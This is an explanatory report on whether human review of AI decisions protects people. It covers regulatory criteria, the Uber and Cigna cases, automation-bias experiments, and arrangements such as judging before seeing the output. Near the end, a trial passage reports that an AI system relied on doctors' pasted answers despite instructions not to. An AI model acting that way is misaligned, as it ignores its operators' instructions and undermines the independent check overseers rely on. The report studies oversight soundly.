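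Samiul Huq argues that when an official relies substantially on an AI recommendation, the steps they take to inform their decision should include asking whether the system is suitable and reliable. This would protect people who aren't covered by the UK's rules on automated decisions because a human was meaningfully involved in their case. The protection is modest because a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it had enough information. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig has questioned whether that test is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can adapt, since facts about the system become more important the more an official depends on it.

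More explanation from the system does not always help the reviewer. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. The clinicians chose less accurately when the software recommended the wrong drug and gave a simple, easily understood explanation. An explanation can make an output more persuasive without giving the reviewer any new way to check it. The reviewer can check the output against the original documents.

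### Time

The AEPD illustrates the time criterion with a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day. Over eight hours, that is about 21 pages a minute. Even a reviewer with authority and training could not properly review the reports at that speed, and many reviewers also have other duties.

No single minimum review time suits every case. As the EDPS points out, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. An organisation can start by dividing its reviewers' daily hours by its daily caseload. If three reviewers each have six hours a day and share 540 cases, they have two minutes per case. That may be enough to check whether a form is signed, but not to read a medical history.

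Average review time can make reviewers seem more or less careful than they are. Reviewers who deal with 500 obvious cases in seconds and spend the rest of the day on the 40 difficult ones will have a low average, though this could be a good use of their time. Leaving a file open during lunch raises the average without adding any review. The EDPS checklist therefore covers working conditions as well as time, including whether reviewers have a maximum workload for each shift and whether they can review without doing other tasks at the same time.

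### Independence

A reviewer who is allowed to disagree with an AI output may still have good reasons not to. The AEPD mentions organisations that limit how many outputs reviewers may dispute, or that impose negative consequences on reviewers who dispute them. An employer that has spent a lot of money on a system may also discourage staff from questioning it.

The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers set volume targets. Employees could stop a wrongful notice, but doing so would have slowed them down. The EDPS concludes that a reviewer also needs what researchers call fitting intentions, a commitment to protect the people affected. It places much of the responsibility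 for these intentions on the employer, whose targets shape them.

A high rate of agreement with a system's outputs is weak evidence, when taken alone, that reviewers lack independence. Spanish police assess domestic violence risks with a system called VioGén, and an external audit found that officers accepted its recommendation 95 percent of the time. To tell whether the officers were deferring to the software, an auditor would have to examine the cases in which the software was wrong.

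In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the issue in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), after hearing about systems that profile prisoners and systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's announcement of the report, states that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not sufficient for meaningful involvement. The committee wants the government to strengthen the UK GDPR's rules.

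According to Crick, the committee expects the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. This is demanding because most reviewers see the output before anything else and cannot then forget it. A strict reading would require reviewers to form an opinion before seeing the output. A milder reading would require them to have other grounds for their conclusion and be willing to act on them. Crick adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act within the time available. The committee's recommendations are not law, but ministers could adopt a similar definition under Article 22D of the UK GDPR.

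### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for reviewers between the provider of a high-risk system and its deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place.

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the Act's list of what the system must enable the people overseeing it to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and stop it safely.

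Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For example, a company that supplies software for ranking job applicants has to let a recruiter see the reasons for a ranking and reject it. The employer using the software has to choose a recruiter who understands the job, train them and let them depart from the ranking. The recruiter can do little if their manager forbids them to reject rankings or if the software shows only a number.

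Neither article expressly mentions time or independence. A court could read "support" to include enough time for the work, but an employer could argue that it means only a technical helpline. The opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) complains that nobody says exactly how companies should comply or who the person should be. Some of that vagueness is unavoidable in a law that covers both exam marking and border control, but it leaves organisations free to give the task to whoever is already there.

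Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The people overseeing the system must be able to "remain aware" of it, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. Humans appear most clearly in charge when they use such systems, but if they nearly always follow the recommendations, the organisation can satisfy every formal requirement and still gain no protection from errors. That would defeat the article's purpose of reducing risks.

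The duty itself is weak because a provider might try to meet it with a sentence at the top of the screen, and a reviewer can know about automation bias and still give in to it. The provider also has no control over many causes of that bias, such as an excessive caseload or a manager who dislikes overrides.

These duties do not yet bind employers, lenders or agencies, because the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus amendment that took effect in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the fields the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, a rejected applicant in the EU who wants to challenge a token review must rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR.

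### Uber's fraud team

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Without an account, a driver cannot get work through the app.

Uber argued that its decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts were not solely automated, because specialist employees investigated the software's warnings and two of them had to agree to each deactivation. A lower court had accepted in 2021 that humans were involved. The Court of Appeal found this involvement insufficient and described it as not much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge its employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts.

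The court's reasons correspond to two of the five criteria. The court could not tell whether the employees were competent because it had no evidence of their qualifications. The employees also had not heard from the drivers, so they lacked information that might have explained a suspicious pattern of trips. A second employee working from the same file would not have solved either problem.

Uber's employees may have studied each case carefully, and the ruling does not prove that they ignored any. But Uber, unlike the drivers, knew what its employees had done, so it was reasonable to expect the company to demonstrate it. If the review was real, a record of how the employees were involved, which the ICO advises keeping, would have helped Uber do so.

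The Ola case was less about reviewers. The company's software assigned drivers fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, which helped determine how it allocated work. The court treated this as automated decision-making and ordered Ola to give the drivers information about it. A driver who is offered fewer trips may suffer as much as one whose account is closed, but there is no single moment when a reviewer would naturally step in.

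### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the American health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. Its software, PxDx, compared the test or procedure on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two did not match, the claim went to a company doctor to sign the denial. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

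Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and would have taken 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A former Cigna doctor told reporters that submitting 50 denials at a time took about ten seconds and did not involve opening the patients' files.

These doctors had medical training and, at least formally, the authority to approve a claim. They lacked the time to use either, and they did not look at the medical records, which could have changed the result. If a patient had an unusual reason for a vitamin D test, it would be in the medical record, not in the code on the claim. A rule that only a doctor may deny treatment would not have helped, because a doctor had signed every denial.

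Cigna disputed the report, saying that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that the company used it for common, inexpensive tests, and that, because the review took place after treatment, nobody went without care. Patients did receive the treatment, but they might then have had to pay for it themselves. If PxDx was only a simple sorting tool, it is fair to ask whether a doctor was needed to match codes on a list. If not, Cigna could have told patients that software had rejected their claims, and they would have known that no doctor had considered their circumstances.

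Policyholders sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. They argued, among other things, that their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. In March 2025 a judge allowed part of the case to continue. By then California's SB 1120 had come into force. The law sets no minimum review time, but it requires the clinician to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, which would be very hard to do in 1.2 seconds.

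### Problems a good reviewer cannot solve

Several of the assumptions the EDPS criticises concern the system rather than the reviewer. Organisations tend to assume that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected and will pass unusual cases to a human, but a system may not detect that a case is unusual. Even if it calculates a high uncertainty, it will still produce an answer unless someone has programmed it to stop. A benefits agency could therefore have excellent reviewers for complicated claims and never send them the claims that need their attention.

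The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whom the EDPS quotes, observed in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The person often cannot repeat the calculation and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A reviewer checking a credit score based on hundreds of variables may notice an absurd result but miss a slightly unfair one.

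Organisations may also use reviewers to excuse a poor system. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended some cancer treatments that were unsafe or incorrect. According to the EDPS, the providers assumed that oncologists would catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it confidently. In its checklist, the EDPS says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, an institution should not put it into use until it has dealt with the risks.

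A high override rate shows that reviewers have real authority, but it may also show that the system is not good enough. If reviewers reverse 30 percent of refusals, the organisation should find out why the software gets so many wrong, since reviewers are unlikely to catch every error.

### Lighter review for low-risk work

Applying all five criteria to every AI output would waste a lot of time. An employee who uses AI to summarise an internal meeting does not need a workload limit or a formal right to override the summary. The EDPS accepts lighter oversight where the risk to people is lower.

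The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) describes how to review AI output for internal uses that do not affect anyone's rights. The reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, including names, dates, amounts, references to policies, and any conclusions. In many cases the reviewer does not need a separate log, because sending the document or closing the ticket already records the approval. For repetitive work, such as using AI to turn scanned pages into text, checking a sample may be enough.

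Oregon's approach is looser than the ICO's position, under which spot checks do not make a set of decisions human, because some people's cases go unchecked. The two are compatible as long as Oregon's staff use the lighter method only for work that does not decide anything about a person. Scanned text can end up in such a decision without anyone noticing, so whether a use is low-risk depends on how the output is used later. For example, if the software reads an income of $1,800 as $7,800, the error is harmless until the agency uses the figure to assess a benefit claim and wrongly refuses it.

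Before releasing an output, an Oregon reviewer should be able to say honestly that they are responsible for it and accept the blame if it is wrong. This test is sensible for a memo the reviewer has just checked, but it would be a poor one for a benefit refusal, because an overworked official might accept responsibility without having had the time or information to examine the decision. For uses it flags as higher-risk, the state requires a more detailed account of the risks, the review and the safeguards.

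## How well reviewers catch wrong outputs

A reviewer can have the authority, training, information, time and independence that regulators ask for and still approve a wrong output. In a 2022 survey, Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other papers that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and compared what these documents require of people with research on what people do. Green argues that people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to use.

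### Two charges against human oversight

Twenty of the 41 policies restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that a human must keep discretion, and ten of these concern American tools that score criminal defendants or families reported to child welfare services. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input.

Green finds little evidence that any of the three approaches protects people. A restriction on solely automated decisions does not cover many of the systems that cause the most protest, because in courts and child welfare offices a person usually makes the final decision already. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites a study in which London police judged live face recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Explanations intended to make human input meaningful have led people in experiments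 to trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's work.

Automation bias takes two forms. A person makes an omission error by failing to act because the system gave no alert, and a commission error by following the system's advice despite contradictory evidence. Many review procedures address only commission errors. An official who reads only the claims that software flagged may notice that a flag is wrong, but will never see a fraud that the software missed.

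However, Green also mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use an algorithm to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. It found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Green's survey therefore better supports the claim that people are unreliable reviewers than the claim that they can never review outputs well.

The second charge is that organisations use human involvement to deflect blame for their systems. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the three companies behind the face recognition technology blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies responsible because they chose to introduce the technology. Austria's public employment service praised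 its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when the public objected.

Green finds a similar contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling on sentencing. A risk score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a court has no reason to use a score that may only confirm the sentence the judge would have passed anyway.

These examples show organisations using human review as a defence, but they don't show how many flawed systems the organisations would have abandoned without it. An agency that could not promise human review might drop its system, or it might run the system with no reviewer. Green would prefer agencies to justify each system publicly before adopting it. The first charge is easier to test, because researchers can give people wrong outputs and count how many they catch.

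### What review does to the error rate

The effect of review on accuracy depends on three quantities. A share *e* of the system's outputs is wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of those wrong outputs, and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. In a yes-or-no decision, the error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the wrong outputs that the reviewer missed, and the second is the right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changed. Automation bias lowers *d*. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads reviewers to reject a system's output even when it is right, which raises *f*.

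Suppose a reviewer corrects 30 percent of wrong outputs and overturns 2 percent of right ones. If the system is wrong in 10 percent of cases, the reviewer leaves errors in 7 percent of all cases and introduces errors in another 1.8 percent, so the error rate falls to 8.8 percent. If the system is wrong in only 2 percent of cases, the reviewer leaves errors in 1.4 percent and introduces errors in almost 2 percent, so the error rate rises to 3.4 percent. The table shows the results for the same reviewer with systems that have different error rates.

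| Error rate before review | Error rate after review | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.6% | 79% |
| 10% | 8.8% | 63% |
| 6.25% | 6.25% | 50% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 2.3% | 7% |

Review reduces errors only when *e* is greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*). For this reviewer the threshold is 6.25 percent, or one case in 16. The last column helps explain why overrides can look so bad in research. The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but most overrides are right when the system errs in 10 percent of cases and most are wrong when it errs in 2 percent, because the reviewer then has far more right outputs to change by mistake than wrong ones to correct.

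Both *d* and *f* probably change as a system improves. The remaining errors may be less obvious, and a reviewer who sees one wrong output in 200 may stop looking for errors, so *d* could fall. The reviewer might also learn to trust the system and overturn fewer right outputs, which would lower *f*.

An organisation cannot work out *d* or *f* from a log of overrides alone. Suppose a system is wrong 10 percent of the time and its reviewers override 5 percent of its outputs, the rate at which Spanish police overrode VioGén's. The final error rate could be anywhere from 5 percent, if every override corrects a mistake, to 15 percent, if every override creates one. To measure *d* and *f*, someone has to know which outputs were wrong, as researchers usually do in experiments.

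### Experiments up to 2024

Most of the best-known experiments predate 2025. They used AI systems weaker than current ones, or systems that were only presented as AI, so they are better evidence about people than about AI.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, which is the arrangement most oversight rules are written for.

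On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. In the experiments where the AI was better than people, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone. Where people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. An agency whose officials have always decided alone can therefore expect some benefit from giving them an AI system, but an agency that already has a system more accurate than its officials has reason to fear that the officials will make its results worse.

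One of the pooled studies shows the difference. The researchers changed the task but kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy of 73 percent the same. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI.

People raised the error rate from the AI's 27 percent to 31 percent for hotel reviews, but lowered it from 27 to 10 percent for birds. To lower it that far, they must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's wrong answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. An employer therefore cannot assume that someone who reviews one kind of output well will do as well with another.

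Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, even though many policies rely on explanations. However, results varied greatly between experiments, and the tasks researchers choose may not resemble the work of a benefits office. The experiments also had to test people and AI systems separately, which excluded tasks that neither can do alone.

Professional experience helps reviewers catch wrong outputs, but less than one might hope. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 breast X-rays looked, using the standard scale for such images. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

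| Experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was correct | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is roughly *d*, and *f* is 100 percent minus the middle column. If 30 percent of suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists would lower the error rate only slightly, to about 29 percent, while the inexperienced ones would raise it to about 38 percent. These figures are rough because the scale has several categories and two competent radiologists can choose neighbouring ones, so some of *f* is ordinary disagreement. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have led the radiologists to trust the system, as a long run of good results would in a hospital.

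The less experienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was, which could lead to a needless biopsy. This is understandable, since a junior doctor may find it easier to defend an unnecessary test than a missed cancer.

### Judges and risk scores

Many American judges see a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It is hard to evaluate judges who depart from the score, because records show whether a released defendant missed a hearing or faced a new charge, but nobody learns what would have happened if a jailed defendant had been released.

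Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a method to deal with these missing outcomes. They applied it to decisions that judges made in one US city from October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by NBER, the research organisation that issued the paper. They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

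The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, according to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Banning overrides would prevent many mistakes but lose the skill of these judges, and a court would have to identify them to do better than a ban.

A recommendation can also change a judge's decision without changing the judge's view of the defendant. Albright (2023) studied bail judges in Kentucky, who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common. Albright thinks the recommendations may have reduced judges' liability for mistakes. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can cite that advice if the person commits another crime.

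Kentucky's judges also differed in how often they followed the recommendations, and lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. This could happen even if every judge treated defendants equally, for example if judges in mostly white areas followed lenient recommendations more often. An auditor who examined one judge at a time might miss it.

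*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned which cases came with a risk assessment. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made the decisions less accurate. The language model is now at least two years old, so that part of the comparison may no longer hold. Together, the two studies suggest that courts should not assume that either a judge or a risk score will be more accurate than the other.

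Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on judges and risk assessment and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A modest average effect can be consistent with Albright's result, which applies only to marginal cases. But if judges mostly ignore the scores, they are making their own decisions rather than reviewing the AI's output, and the public is paying for a tool that changes little.

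### Recruiters and lenders who knew that the AI discriminated

The AI Act relies on human oversight partly to protect fundamental rights, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023. People in these professions would review such systems at work, and 55 percent of the participants often used decision-support software.

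The applicants were real people who had already completed a task. Those seeking jobs had added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes, and those seeking loans had decided how much of some borrowed money to repay. Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received recommendations from a "generic" system that used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

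The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

This weak influence still changed who was disadvantaged. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair system they favoured neither sex, and with the generic system they discriminated against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences mattered as much with AI as without it.

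Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. That fits the low rate at which they followed the recommendations. The professionals would mostly have earned significantly more by following either system completely. But even though they resisted a system in most cases, they still absorbed its bias. A company that saw its recruiters disagree with the software almost half the time might wrongly conclude that the software could not be making its hiring less fair.

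The experiment also leaves unclear which outputs a reviewer should treat as wrong. The generic systems predicted performance correctly in about 91 or 92 percent of cases, and the fair ones in 84.5 percent. These figures may be too high, because the researchers had no separate data for a final test. Still, following the discriminatory recommendation often paid. A professional who did so was not overlooking a prediction error, although choosing applicants by gender is generally unlawful.

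In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said their role was to represent their employer, and they were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override a system, and said they got no feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. If a bank pays staff for profitable loans, it is asking them to act against their own interests when it expects them to catch discrimination.

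EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (January 2025) concluded that human oversight alone could not prevent discrimination and might perpetuate it. The finding is awkward for the Commission, which had proposed the AI Act's oversight requirement. But the experiment did not test everything in that requirement, because the professionals had no training in the system's weaknesses and could not ask applicants for more information.

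### Recruiters who copied a hidden bias

A newer American experiment found that people deferred to AI much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people recruited online to shortlist applicants for 16 jobs. The jobs ranged from computer systems analyst to housekeeper (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

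In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three applicants to interview. Four of the applicants were equally qualified men. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth résumé had been written for a different job. Anyone who ignored the fifth applicant therefore had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

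The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its bias. Its moderate bias copied the preferences they had measured in three real language models. When severely biased, the AI recommended only white applicants or only non-white ones. The participants did not know the study was about race. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| AI's recommendations | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
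|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately pro-non-white | 26% | 25% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90% |
| Severely pro-non-white | 0% | 9% |

People who showed no racial preference on their own reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. They resisted the severe bias slightly but still followed it about 90 percent of the time. For low-paid jobs, the figure was about 85 percent.

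Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were 44.6 percent less likely to favour white applicants for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white ones. Hiring experience made no significant difference to the AI's influence. An employer therefore learns little by asking recruiters whether they rely on the software.

No individual choice in this experiment was a visible mistake. A shortlist of two white men and one Black man from four equally qualified applicants is defensible. The discrimination appears only when many shortlists favor the same group, so even a conscientious recruiter who sees one file at a time cannot catch it. In the formula, *e* would have to describe the whole set of decisions, and *d* would be close to zero for someone who reviews single cases.

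The participants were not professional recruiters and had little at stake. In 345 of 2,300 rounds (15 percent), they shortlisted the applicant whose résumé was for another job, and Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds. Professionals might read more carefully, though a recruiter with hundreds of files may be no more attentive. The researchers chose the time limit, roughly a minute for each qualified applicant, to match real screening.

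The European professionals often ignored the AI, while the American participants nearly copied it. One likely reason is that the American applicants were equally good, so participants used the recommendation to break a tie. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, so the professionals could form their own opinions. If this explanation is right, recruiters will defer most when the candidates are close, which is also when they most need help and when an unfair preference is hardest to see.

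Neither system could generate written arguments for its choices, as current language models can. The European system showed the weight it gave each characteristic, and the American one only marked the applicants it recommended. A fluent paragraph on why one applicant is better might persuade more people, or it might include a false statement that an attentive recruiter could catch by checking the résumé.

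### Deference that depends on the person

Reviewers differ in when they defer to AI. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on AI selectively, depending on whether it supported what they already believed. In two such experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance together with evidence that contradicted it. They did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. In the second, however, they tended to accept a prediction of poor performance from either source if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

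Selective deference is harder to detect than general deference because the overall correction rate can still look good. Suppose reviewers correct 40 percent of wrong outputs about most people but only 10 percent of those about a minority that makes up a fifth of cases. If the system is equally accurate for both groups, the reviewers correct 34 percent overall, a higher rate than that of the reviewer in the first table, but they give the minority very little protection.

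Training may help some reviewers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the United States Military Academy were less susceptible to automation bias than the general public and had more realistic views of AI. The paper concludes that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce the risk. This is consistent with Green's less hopeful reading of older research, which was that training can weaken automation bias but not eliminate it.

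The academy also selects its students, and people who choose a military career may differ from others in ways unrelated to training. Comparing the two groups cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of these differences. To find out whether a course works, an employer would have to give it to some reviewers and not to others, then test both groups on outputs that contain known errors.

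*What is Human in Judgment?* also found that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. Someone who learns to distrust a system may catch more wrong outputs but also reject more right ones. If training raised *d* from 30 to 50 percent and *f* from 2 to 5 percent, review of a system that errs in 10 percent of cases would leave 9.5 percent of decisions wrong, compared with 8.8 percent before the training.

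### When the system is better than its reviewer

Oversight rules rely on reviewers knowing enough to recognise a mistake. That is doubtful when an organisation adopted the system because it predicts better than its staff. Green adds that judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published that month in *Science*, in which the company's diagnostic system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

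The study compared AI with physicians but did not test physicians reviewing the AI's diagnoses. It therefore gives an estimate of *e*, 17 percent on the hard cases, but none of *d* or *f*. Physicians who make more errors than the AI when working alone could still improve on its results if they could recognize its particular mistakes. On the hard cases, a physician who rejected 5 percent of its right diagnoses would have to correct more than 24 percent of its wrong ones to reduce the total number of errors. Vaccaro and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that physicians would improve on the AI, because people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than people. But the systems in those results were older and the tasks mostly different, and a real patient can tell a physician things that a simulated case leaves out.

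### What an error rate leaves out

The formula weights every error equally, though people rarely do. Suppose software flags 1,000 claims as fraudulent and 20 of the claimants are innocent. The reviewer who corrects 30 percent of wrong outputs and overturns 2 percent of right ones would clear 6 innocent people and let about 20 guilty ones go. Total errors would rise from 20 to about 34. The review would still be worthwhile to anyone who thinks a false accusation is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a missed fraud, and many people would consider it much worse than that.

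An agency can weight the two kinds of error and repeat the calculation, but choosing the weights for a fraud system is partly a political decision. A vendor that reports only overall accuracy has in effect weighted both errors equally.

An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate among people in unusual situations. Suppose one person in 20 has unusual circumstances, and a system is wrong for 30 percent of these people and 0.5 percent of everyone else, or about 2 percent overall. If the same reviewer checks every case, the error rate falls from 30 to about 22 percent for unusual cases but rises from 0.5 to 2.3 percent for everyone else. Review raises the overall error rate but helps the people for whom the system was wrong most often. It would help them more if the reviewer heard from them, because *d* is likely to be low when the decisive fact is missing from the file.

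Some decisions have no agreed right answer to measure a reviewer against. Whether dismissal is too harsh for a first offence, for example, depends on a judgement about fairness. Researchers can count how often a manager departs from the software in these cases, but not how often the manager is right. Even in the bail studies, "accuracy" covers only predictions of what defendants will do, while a judge may also have to consider how detention would affect a defendant's children.

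Finally, a reviewer may be there to listen to the person affected, give reasons or answer for the result, and the formula measures none of these. An agency could accept a slightly higher error rate in return for them. It should still check how its reviewers perform, because someone who approves 70 percent of wrong outputs may not be examining the cases at all. If so, the review adds errors without giving claimants a hearing.

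## Arrangements that make review more effective

Reviewers often miss wrong outputs, and how often they do so depends partly on how their organisation arranges the work. The organisation can change when reviewers see the output, what else they see, how many cases they get and who checks their work afterwards. All of these changes require time or money, and researchers have tested some far more than others. As before, *d* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *f* is the share of right outputs that they wrongly overturn.

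### Judging before seeing the output

In one arrangement, the reviewer reads the file and records a decision before seeing the AI output, then chooses whether to change the decision. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. An auditor can also compare the first and final decisions to see how often the output changed the reviewer's mind. The main drawback is that the reviewer has to decide every case in full, including the easy ones.

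Results for forcing functions are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which they reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. However, three such designs failed in a study where 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. People tend to find the most effective designs frustrating, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). If reviewers must answer before they see the AI output, a frustrated reviewer may enter any answer to reach it, so an organisation should check that these first answers are better than guesses.

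*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI system's opinion on difficult cases either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw it first scored 85 percent and those who saw it afterward scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw it first did better by about 9 points on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so relying on it heavily usually helped doctors. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how well either order protects patients from a wrong output.

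In the trial, the doctors who answered first also pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI was meant to analyse the case independently, but it seems to have relied on those answers despite instructions not to. An organisation that wants two separate opinions also has to keep the reviewer's answer from the system.

People who record their own judgement before seeing the AI's output still move towards it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which experts who had already made their own estimate moved, on average, about halfway to the AI's.

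### Evidence that is quick to check

A reviewer who sees only a score can either accept it or decide the whole case again. Evidence helps if checking it is quicker than redoing the decision. Across five studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. For example, a benefits officer can check "Income of £1,840, from the payslip on page 3" in a few seconds, but would have to recalculate the income to check "Income too high".

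*The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, suggests asking vendors whether a system can detect its own errors and whether a reader can trace its citations. Buyers can easily test part of this by running the same input three times and looking up the passages the system cites. According to the paper, AI is likely to save little in work that depends on judgement, because checking an answer takes nearly as long as reaching one.

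Evidence that the system selects can also mislead. The system may cite a real payslip on page 3 but omit a second one on page 9. Reviewers therefore need to look for evidence that would prove the output wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote software. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a fault.

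### Planted errors

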